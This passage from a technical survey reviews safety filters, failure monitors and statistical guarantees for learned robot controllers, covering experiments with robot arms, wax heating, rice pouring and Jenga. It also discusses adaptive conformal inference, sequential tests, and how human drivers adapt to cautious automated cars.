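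In the first design, the filter uses the latent of the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels. In the second, the world model also trains on the safety labels. In the third, a separate encoder trains on the safety labels alone and serves only the filter, so the planner's model does not change. For all three, the experimenters calibrated the filter to a miss rate of 2 percent, using one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes.

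They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter separates a pair if its decision is correct in both scenes.

| | Planner's latent | Latent trained jointly with safety labels | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
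| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

All three filters met the 2 percent limit to within sampling error, but the first filter missed 15.3 percent of the unsafe actions that the block caused. Most unsafe actions involved walls, and the filter missed few enough of these to keep its overall miss rate low. If the ball moved to a maze where the block was the only danger, the same filter's miss rate could rise to about 15 percent.

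The filter with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two filters. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended at a wall and 11 percent at the block. With the separate-encoder filter, it reached just as many goals with far fewer contacts. The other filters stopped the ball so often that it reached fewer than half of the goals.

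Filters refuse more safe actions when the limit on the miss rate is stricter. At a miss rate of 0.2 percent, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28 percent of safe actions and the filter on the planner's latent refused 67 percent. At 20 percent, all three filters refused about 4 percent, so the choice of encoder made little difference.

The difference comes partly from how well the classifiers use their inputs, not only from what the latents contain. A classifier of the same design that received the ball's full state and the block's position refused 25.9 percent of safe actions at the 2 percent limit, more than the classifier that received the separate safety latent. The true state contains all the relevant information, so the classifier that received it must have used it less well. The scene pairs are better evidence that the planner latents lost information, because the two scenes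 in each pair had almost identical planner latents.

The study covers one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The calibration data came from random actions, whereas the planner chooses actions that its world model predicts will bring the ball closer to the goal. The 2 percent bound therefore does not apply to the planner's proposals, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to them for future work.

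## Experiments with safety filters and failure monitors

A calibrated threshold determines when a filter intervenes, but safety also depends on what the machine does next. Researchers have tested both the thresholds and the responses on physical robots, mostly arms that handle objects on a table, where a failure may spill something or knock over a block but doesn't injure anyone.

### The Simplex architecture

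Safety filters with a backup policy follow a design that engineers have called the Simplex architecture since the 1990s. It combines a learned controller, a monitor that checks the controller's next action, and a trusted backup policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a guarantee for a system of this kind whose dynamics are unknown at first. The backup is a simple linear controller with an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controls it. The learned controller may act only if a statistical model predicts that the backup could then very probably return the system to this set within N steps without a failure. The risks at each step add up, so a total risk of 1 percent over 1,000 steps allows only 0.001 percent per step.

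The proof assumes that the backup policy and its invariant set are known. An engineer can often compute both for a machine with well-understood dynamics, but nobody has usable equations for the dynamics of an open bag of sweets. Researchers working on tasks without such equations often learn the backup policy from data too, and the proof then does not apply.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter, which learns both its monitor and its backup from the predictions of a world model. A classifier gives each latent z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the robot's images look safe and negative if they show a failure. The value of a latent is then

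V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent that the model predicts after action a, and E is the average over its possible predictions.

The minimum makes the current value equal to the worst margin in the predicted future. Suppose the margins along the best available course are 3, 1, −2 and 4. Working backwards, the value is 4 at the last step, min(−2, 4) = −2 at the step before, and −2 at the two earlier steps. If the filter added the margins instead, the total would be 6, and the later recovery would hide the failure. Because the formula assumes the best action at every step, a negative value means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The backup policy chooses the actions with the highest values.

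In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one failed run, the value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 percent.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 in which sweets spilled. To get a controller that would fail often, they trained it on demonstrations in which someone lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, from 11 to 4 out of 15. In three of the four remaining spills, less than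 5 percent of the bag's contents fell out.

Averaging in the formula can hide a risk. If the value after an action is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.4 in the simulated test, so the filter would accept a 10 percent chance of failure. The filter also depends entirely on the world model. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exact solution would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". That representation may omit a hidden variable.

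### Heating wax without seeing its temperature

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested safety filters on a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C. They trained one filter on images from a colour camera and another on both colour and infrared images, which show temperature. The training data were 180 recordings of an arm lifting the pan, with safety labels from the infrared camera.

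The controller kept the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with infrared did so in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of its 20 trials.

Late intervention does not explain most of these failures. The colour-only filter intervened at about 69 °C on average, although the temperature varied widely from trial to trial. Its backup policy then left the pan where it was. The world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. In tests on recorded data, it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the model with infrared.

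A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how such a backup policy can arise. A vehicle starts on a hot disc and has to leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows burn marks only after it has left. With infrared, the backup policy accelerated off the disc. With colour alone, the policy had learned to avoid images of failure, so it stopped on the disc, where the images never show a burn, and the vehicle inevitably overheated.

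Twenty trials is a small sample. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, even 20 lifts out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The experimenters also reported the best version of each filter from its training run. They ended a trial when the robot lifted the pan or the model's own classifier judged that the wax had overheated, so the 85 percent is the share of trials in which the pan was left on the hotplate, not the share with a measured burn. These choices could shift the rates, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between 3 lifts and 20.

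### How much an image reveals about safety

Kim and colleagues propose a test that a developer can run before building a filter. It measures the mutual information between an image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference divided by H(Y) ranges from 0, if the image gives no information about safety, to 1, if it fully determines the label. The estimate comes from training a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measuring how much its predictions reduce the uncertainty.

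The colour images scored 0.221 and the infrared images 0.801. Their accuracies were much closer, at 87.0 and 96.9 percent, but accuracy is misleading here because most of the images are safe. If 10 percent of images showed overheated wax, a classifier that labelled every image "safe" would be right 90 percent of the time.

The test gives a lower bound, so a low score could also mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information. The published scores for wax are based on 40 recordings, only 4 of which were used for the final evaluation. The test also needs correct safety labels, which in this experiment came from the infrared camera. A developer can use the test to check whether a camera reveals a hidden variable that someone has thought to measure, but it cannot detect a variable that is also missing from the labels.

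Once developers know which measurement is missing, they may need it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared ones. Its mutual information score was still only 0.15, because the extra training adds no information to the colour images. Even so, the robot lifted the pan every time with this model's filter.

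| Filter | Pans lifted | Approximate wax temperature at intervention (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 69 ± 6 °C |
| Colour only, trained to predict infrared | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4 °C |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5 °C |

The third model apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not estimate the wax's temperature. Its filter therefore intervened earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

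### Pouring from a bottle that may be full

In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Colour images scored 0.962 for mutual information because rice on the table is plainly visible. The test measures only what an image shows about the present, so it does not capture how hard it is to predict a spill.

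In 50 trials with a full bottle, the experimenters let the robot spill and recorded the world models' predictions. The colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which can reveal whether the bottle is full, made this mistake only once.

The model's lack of information about the bottle's contents only partly explains its low spill predictions. The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings, so if tilting a full bottle always causes a spill, a model without that information should predict about a 50 percent chance of a spill when the bottle is tilted.

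The experimenters then used conformal prediction to correct the thresholds, with the 50 spills as calibration data and a permitted miss rate of 12 percent. The colour-only filter now stopped any action with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24 percent. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill in 7 of 50 runs, or 14 percent, which is consistent with the target for a sample of this size.

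With an empty bottle, the colour-only filter stopped 82 percent of the harmless pours and the filter with touch stopped 40 percent. The colour-only filter stopped 86 percent of pours from full bottles, so it treated full and empty bottles almost alike. Calibration kept its misses near the limit by making it stop most pours.

The guarantee covers only the kind of spill in the calibration data. All 50 spills came from a controller trained to tip the bottle over. A controller that spills by accident, for example by moving a full bottle too fast, could produce action sequences that the filter scores differently.

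### Disagreement as a sign of unseen failures

A classifier trained on spills cannot be relied on to recognise a kind of failure missing from its data, and the world model may also fail to predict it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area which no training run had entered. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would let the car continue.

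UNISafe treats an unfamiliar action as a possible failure. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent, all on the same data but from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and UNISafe subtracts the networks' average individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. If all the networks predict the same wide range, the difference is zero, so the action counts as familiar even though its outcome is random. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, the difference is large.

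With u for this disagreement and ε for a threshold, the margin in the value formula becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the images show a failure or if the networks disagree too much, so the backup policy steers away from both. Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out familiar recordings, which limits false alarms but not misses, as with any threshold calibrated on successes alone.

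The filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
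| UNISafe with a simpler measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the robot still failed in one run out of five. The simpler measure, which does not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness, led to slightly fewer failures, but the filter intervened so often that more than a quarter of the runs did not finish.

On a real robot that plays Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought down the tower. The tower fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the ordinary latent filter. However, the blocks always had the same arrangement, and replayed commands do not respond to the filter as a person or a controller would.

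In a simpler experiment, disagreement partly made up for missing failure data but added nothing once the data included enough failures. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, and the researchers varied how many random drives they added to 1,000 careful ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states, which is 50 percent for guessing. With no random drives, and so no failures in the data, the ordinary filter scored 50 percent and UNISafe 84 percent. With 500 random drives, failures made up 6.7 percent of the data and both filters scored 97 percent.

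### Monitors trained on successes alone

A failure monitor can also work without a backup policy and only raise an alarm. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn from successful runs by imitating people. It computes an unfamiliarity score at every step and compares it with a threshold that varies during the task. They set the threshold using further successful runs, aiming to raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of them.

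The most reliable of the scores they compared uses a network trained to map observations from successful runs to a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to map to a point far from zero, and the score is its squared distance from zero. Another score is the error of a network trained on successful runs to copy the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. This error grows when the input is unfamiliar.

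The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the experimenters moved the camera by 10 cm in simulation, and crumpled the real towel or replaced it with one of a new colour. The score that did best on each task had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. A developer who had to choose a score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 75 percent could mean that the monitor detects half of all failures with no false alarms, or three quarters of them with false alarms in a quarter of successful runs.

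Some tests also contained few failures. One test on the real robot had 2 failures in 20 runs, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. The thresholds for the real robot were based on 17 to 30 successful runs.

Alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. On average, the fastest scores raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. This is early enough to save time on a failed task, but it may be too late to prevent damage. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score could miss a danger that only the camera shows.

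### Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) divides failures into two kinds and uses a separate detector for each. Its monitor, Sentinel, first appeared in 2024.

The first detector, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. Many robot controllers plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much their distribution over the overlap has changed. It adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds those of nearly all successful runs.

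A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. The second detector is a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It takes a video of the run so far and a description of the task, and outputs whether the robot is making progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to produce an output, so Sentinel relies on STAC for failures that need a fast response.

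In simulated tests dominated by consistent failures, STAC alone detected 44 percent of them and the combination detected 93 percent, but the combination also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Even a monitor that misses 26 percent of failures would detect all 10 about 5 percent of the time.

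Sentinel took an average of 9.6 seconds to detect a failure in the chair task. A car at 15 m/s would travel 144 m in that time. Agia says the method detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, and that a guarantee on detection would require data from failed runs.

STAC did much worse when Xu and colleagues tested it on their own tasks, without the vision-language model. On average, successful runs of the nut task took 151 steps, but STAC raised its alarms after 352. Its threshold is a total that successful runs reach only at the end, so if a failing robot's plans change at a normal rate, the alarm comes after a successful run would have ended. With a threshold that varied over time, the alarms came after 119 steps on average. A monitor's results on one set of tasks are therefore weak evidence about its speed or accuracy on another.

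### Unfamiliarity and danger

UNISafe and FAIL-Detect both treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, which causes false alarms when a controller handles something new well. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41 percent of runs. Monitors that compared the robot's observations with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run. FAIL-Detect had a similar problem on the real robot. When its threshold was set using only runs in ordinary conditions, most versions became less accurate in unfamiliar conditions, and in some tests a version flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones.

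Seo and colleagues had to correct for this by hand in the simulated car experiment. Leaving the training area was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would have prevented it. They used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside that area. A developer can do this only after deciding, from other knowledge, which unfamiliar places are safe.

The opposite error is more serious for safety. A full bottle of rice looks like an empty one, and both are common in the training data, so the scene is familiar. UNISafe's measure is also designed to exclude the resulting uncertainty. If a hidden variable makes the outcome vary, each network can learn the full range of outcomes, and the method treats the variation as randomness, not as disagreement between the networks.

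### Whether the backup is safe

In a Simplex system, engineers verify the backup policy separately from the learned controller. A latent safety filter learns its backup policy from the same world model that it uses to detect danger, so one error in the model can disable both the backup and the detection. This happened in the wax experiment, where the robot's backup did nothing useful because the world model modeled lifting poorly.

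UNISafe treats a situation as unfamiliar if the networks disagree too much even about the backup's next action. The robot then stops and asks for help. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, and stopped the robot when they changed the scene more drastically.

The backup has to be safe in the situations that trigger the alarm, which are often the ones with the least data. Stopping is a good response for an arm next to a tower of blocks, but it would leave a pan of wax on the hotplate, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. In the rice experiment, the backup was to hold the hand still, which helps only if the bottle has not yet tilted far enough to pour.

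Sometimes an engineer can solve this without any data. Lifting the pan stops the heating whatever the temperature of the wax, and an engineer needs to know only how a hotplate works to write that as a backup rule. The colour-only filter often intervened below 72 °C, so with this backup it would probably have saved many of the 17 pans that it left on the heat.

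## Keeping a guarantee valid during operation

A safety guarantee for a learned controller holds only while the conditions it assumes remain true. Most such guarantees eventually stop being valid because the weather changes, developers update the software, and people adapt as they learn how the machine behaves. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), a thesis on safe control, lists changing objectives and dynamics among the persistent obstacles to provable guarantees outside structured settings.

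If a "lifelong" guarantee means that the machine will probably never fail, the risk per trip can't stay constant, because even a small constant risk makes a failure almost certain over enough trips. To keep the total risk below 1 percent forever, a developer would have to keep reducing the permitted risk, for example by allowing 0.5 percent in the first year and halving it every year after that. In the tenth year, the developer would have to show a risk below 0.001 percent, in conditions that may have changed several times.

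Practical methods give weaker guarantees. Some bound only the average error rate over a long period, and others give a guarantee for current conditions and renew it when those conditions change. Stronger lifelong assurance is still a research aim. Nakahira, whose group developed the certificate for hidden variables, is working on it with funding from the US National Science Foundation's *CAREER* programme until June 2030.

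### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets a threshold once, from held-out data. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every outcome. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second and draws a region around that point. An error means that the pedestrian ends up outside the region. The developer chooses a target error rate α, and the software updates a working level α(t) after each step:

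α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error)

Here error is 1 if the pedestrian left the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower working level gives a larger region, so each error enlarges the region and each correct prediction shrinks it slightly.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The working level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the region covers everything below 0, which rules out errors, and is empty above 1, which makes every prediction an error. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average error approaches α. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.01, the average is within one percentage point of the target after 2,000 steps. This bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent, so the method needs no assumption that the future resembles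 the past.

The method suits errors that are frequent, visible and harmless in themselves, such as a pedestrian stepping slightly outside a predicted region. It is dangerous when the errors are rare failures. Suppose a designer applies the same rule to a safety filter and counts only collisions as errors. Each step without a collision raises the working level by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so 100 such steps raise it from 0.01 to 0.06. At ten decisions a second, this takes ten seconds. After a little over three minutes the level reaches 1, and the filter accepts every action.

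The safeguard has then loosened completely without any evidence that it was too strict. The first collision lowers the level by only about 0.05, so returning it to 0.01 would take 20 collisions. The average stays on target because the quiet steps offset the later collisions. A smaller γ slows the loosening but also slows the response to real errors.

The designer can prevent the drift by capping the level at its starting value. The upper bound on errors still holds, because the cap can only make the filter stricter. With the numbers above, any period of T steps then contains at most 0.01T + 1.2 errors. After one collision, the filter rejects every action for about eight seconds. But the bound still allows 361 collisions in an hour of driving, so a 1 percent average is useless for collisions, with or without the cap.

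The update also requires someone or something to observe each error, but nobody sees what a refused action would have done.

An average also treats all errors alike. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* instead controls the average severity of the worst outcomes, again without a model of how the data are generated. This method too adapts as outcomes arrive, so it cannot learn how severe a kind of accident is before one happens.

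### Tests that a developer can check at any time

A developer may instead leave the threshold alone and look for signs that the guarantee no longer holds. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm only if the developer runs it once. If the developer repeats the test after every trip, it will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually.

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score, which is like a gambler's money. Suppose a certificate guarantees at most one failure in 10,000 trips, and the developer worries that the rate has risen to one in 100. The score starts at 1. After each trip, the software multiplies the score by the probability of that trip's outcome at the higher rate, divided by the probability of the same outcome at the guaranteed rate. A failure multiplies the score by 100, and a safe trip multiplies it by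 0.99/0.9999.

If the promise holds, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every trip, indefinitely, with a total false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent.

Every safe trip lowers this score, so the test cannot raise an alarm before the first failure. A single failure raises an alarm if it happens within about the first 160 trips. After 1,000 safe trips, the score is so low that three failures in quick succession are needed to raise one.

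Safe trips can still support the conclusion that the failure rate is below p. To test the claim that the rate is at least p, the software multiplies the score by 1/(1 − p) after each safe trip and sets it to zero after a failure. The score reaches 20 after about 3/p safe trips, which matches the 3/n rule. The software can then reject the claim that the rate was at least p on every trip, but the rate may have been low for most of the record and risen recently.

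To detect a change before the first failure, the developer has to test a quantity the machine measures often. Suppose 5 percent of stops in the calibration data were clearly longer than predicted, and worn brakes raise this share to 30 percent. Each long stop multiplies the score by 6 and each ordinary one by 0.74, so the alarm comes after about a dozen stops with worn brakes, possibly before anyone is hurt.

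That calculation assumes that the brakes were worn from the start. If they wear out after 100 good stops, the score has fallen so far that the alarm takes about 70 more stops. Developers can solve this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The test then detects the worn brakes after about two dozen stops. With the reset, a false alarm will happen eventually, but an alarm level of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 stops between false alarms.

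None of this helps if the change leaves no trace in the measurements, as when more children start to play behind parked buses.

### Adjusting to new conditions and constraints

After an alarm, the developer needs a valid certificate for the new conditions. Engineers can prepare for changes they foresee by computing the set of recoverable states in advance for many values of a parameter, such as road grip. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) describes this approach as precomputing families of reachable sets. For the braking car, the boundary of each set is the stopping distance. At 15 m/s, this distance grows from the earlier 18.75 m to 56 m if the road allows only 2 m/s² of braking. The car looks up the set for the current grip or, if the grip is uncertain, the smallest set consistent with the available information.

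The lookup is fast, but the engineer has to list the relevant parameters beforehand, and the car has to measure them or have limits for them. If the car detects ice only when it brakes, it has been using the wrong set until then. The number of sets also grows quickly, since ten values each for grip, load and wind require 1,000 sets.

Agrawal and colleagues address changes in what counts as a failure. For example, a robot that sweeps clutter off a table may have to keep one area clear today and collect objects in the same area tomorrow. Their method extends the latent safety filter by letting the user specify the forbidden condition with an image. The filter's margin then measures how different the current latent is from the latent of that image. During training, the method treats any image from the recordings as a possible constraint, so the filter doesn't have to be retrained when the user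 chooses a new one.

In tests with a simulated vehicle and a real robot arm, the adjustable filter performed about as well on a given constraint as a filter trained only for that constraint. A conformal threshold controls how close the robot may come to the forbidden condition. The threshold's guarantee covers the similarity measure, but the filter applies the threshold to a learned prediction of future similarity, on the assumption that the prediction errors are small. The constraint must also be visible, so a colour image could not specify an upper limit of 72 °C for the robot with the wax pan.

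*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) describes a controller whose world model changes during operation, whereas the method above keeps the model fixed. After each observation, the controller computes the surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that observation. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. The safety margin is proportional to the surprise, so it is ten times as wide in the second case. The controller also adjusts the model's parameters by a limited amount.

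The limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing erratically, but it also slows recovery. If a parameter is wrong by 1 and can change by at most 0.01 per step, correcting it takes at least 100 steps. In simulations with abrupt changes in the dynamics and the sensors, the controller adapted safely and recovered quickly.

The safety proof requires a margin that covers one standard deviation of the prediction error. For a single normally distributed error, this leaves a 16 percent chance of a violation at a constraint's limit, so a stricter guarantee needs a wider margin. The model estimates this standard deviation and may underestimate it just after a sudden change.

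### Repairing a controller and its certificate

A monitor can also look for states where the certificate is wrong. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) trains a controller and a barrier function h together, then monitors both while the system runs. The monitor reports a violation if the system enters an unsafe state, if h is negative, or if h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. It estimates h's rate of change from two successive observations.

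The monitor can detect problems before a failure occurs. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 15 m/s and 25 m from an obstacle has an h of 6.25 and must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. If the learned controller brakes at only 3 m/s², h falls at 7.5 per second, faster than the permitted 6.25 per second. The monitor records a violation while the car can still stop. A second version estimates the time left until a violation and warns if it is too short.

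The method adds the recorded violations to the training data, retrains the controller and the barrier function, and repeats this until the monitor finds no more violations. On two simulated control tasks, this improved the safety of controllers trained with a leading method. It works without known dynamics but requires a known set of unsafe states, direct observation of the state, and a system that has no random disturbances and that the developer can run repeatedly. It has no backup policy, so a warning alone does not prevent a failure.

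Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee correctness without further assumptions about the dynamics. A clean final round is evidence only about the states the system visited. If a repaired controller still violates its certificate in one run out of 1,000, it has a 90 percent chance of passing a round of 100 runs. Repeating the loop until a round is clean makes such a pass more likely. The developer therefore needs a fresh test after the last repair.

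### Expanding a region known to be safe

Repair needs data from states near the edge of safety, which careful operation seldom provides. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) collect such data by starting from a control setting known to be safe and moving outwards.

As a simple example, suppose a robot must stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95, and this probability changes by at most 0.1 for each 1 m/s of approach speed. If tests at 1 m/s establish a probability of 0.99, speeds up to 1.4 m/s also meet the requirement. If tests at 1.4 m/s then establish 0.985, the robot may try speeds up to 1.75 m/s. Each test speed is known to meet the requirement before the test begins, and the result can extend the range of permitted speeds.

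Brogat-Motte and colleagues do this for systems with unknown random disturbances. Their method estimates how the state evolves, how likely it is to be safe, and how likely the system is to end where an operator can reset it. It tests the setting with the greatest uncertainty among those that meet both the safety and reset requirements with high confidence, and stops when the uncertainty is small everywhere in the permitted region. They prove that the exploration is safe with high probability and test the method on a simulated system with two state variables.

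The proof requires at least one setting that is known to be safe and one from which a reset is possible. Some machines meet this requirement easily, but a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only before an irreversible reaction starts. The proof also requires a limit on how sharply the probabilities can change, which the developer has to supply from prior knowledge. A patch of ice that the robot reaches only above a certain speed could violate this limit. A cautious limit keeps the method safe but slows exploration.

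The guarantee is weaker than a bound on the safe probability because it requires the system to be safe with probability 1 − ε at each moment, not throughout the run. A system could meet this requirement and still fail once in every run, as in the earlier speed-limit example.

### People who adapt to cautious machines

The methods above measure the controller's surroundings, but people in those surroundings also respond to the controller. A driver who learns that automated cars always yield may start to cut in front of them. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni et al., 2023), from Nakahira's group, uses a model from evolutionary game theory to study how such responses affect risk.

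In the model, human drivers and automated cars meet repeatedly, and each side is either cautious or aggressive in each encounter. The humans gradually shift towards whichever choice has brought them the higher reward, such as a faster trip. They ignore crashes, which are too rare for most drivers to learn from. The rewards and risks come from a simulation of two cars on a narrow, gravel-edged road, with settings for four types of encounter.

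At an intersection with stop signs, a human who meets a cautious car scores 65.5 by being cautious and 96.8 by being aggressive. So if the car is always cautious, all humans end up aggressive. Zhang and colleagues prove this for every type of encounter and several models of human learning. The table compares the risk when both sides are cautious with the risk after humans have adapted to an always-cautious car.

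| Typical encounter | Both cautious | Cautious car, aggressive human | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with stop signs | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | +40% |
| Narrow road with hazards such as falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | −9% |
| Lane change | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | +26% |
| Lane change at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | −23% |

Constant caution raises the long-term risk in two types of encounter and lowers it in the other two. On the road with falling rocks, for example, two cautious drivers take longer to agree on who goes first, which keeps both in danger.

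In the model, making the car yield less often can reduce the risk. When the car at the intersection is aggressive, an aggressive human's payoff is −69.2 and a cautious human's is 17.9. Humans therefore do better by being cautious if the car yields in fewer than about 74 percent of encounters. If it yields slightly less often than that, all humans become cautious and the risk settles at about 0.00086, a fifth lower than with a car that always yields. Zhang and colleagues propose a controller that adjusts how often the car yields to keep humans near the best achievable behaviour.

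This would be hard to justify on a real road. When both sides are aggressive, the risk is 0.00147, so a car that stopped yielding to drivers who already push in would at first make the intersection more dangerous. The model also includes only two choices, and neither side can switch during an encounter.

*Control and Adaptation Under Latent Risk and Nonstationary Interactions* (Nakahira, 2025), a talk abstract, reports that experiments with human subjects also found that worst-case control can lead opponents to adapt in ways that increase later risk. The abstract doesn't describe the experiments' design or give the size of the effect, so the numbers above are evidence only about simulated drivers.

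Other experiments support parts of the argument. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people repeatedly met an automated car that tried to influence them, for example to make them slow down. They passed it more often by the end than at the start (p < 0.001). Growing skill is an unlikely explanation, because they had practised beforehand until they drove at an expert level. The experiment shows that people adapt to a machine, but its results concern passing and progress along the road, not crashes.

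Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how people drive when their own cars have a safety aid. Over the internet, 150 pairs of people steered small robot cars towards each other for ten rounds. Whoever left the road to give way lost time and money. Without an aid, exactly one of the two drivers gave way in 34.6 percent of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 percent. Automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment, lowered it to 4.7 percent, because most drivers kept going and relied on the car to swerve.

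Automatic steering also reduced collisions while it was on. The more worrying result is that the 15 pairs who lost the aid after five rounds did not go back to giving way in the remaining five. An update that removes or weakens a safety function could therefore leave people with habits that depended on it, although the evidence from so few pairs and rounds is limited.

A certificate can take some of these reactions into account. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the robot's ability to learn during an encounter when planning, because ignoring it makes the robot needlessly cautious. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) updates the controller in stages and uses robust conformal prediction to allow for how other people's behaviour changes in response. It demonstrates safety guarantees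 in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. A robust threshold still needs a limit on how much people's behaviour will change after each update, and a driver who discovers that a car always yields may change abruptly.

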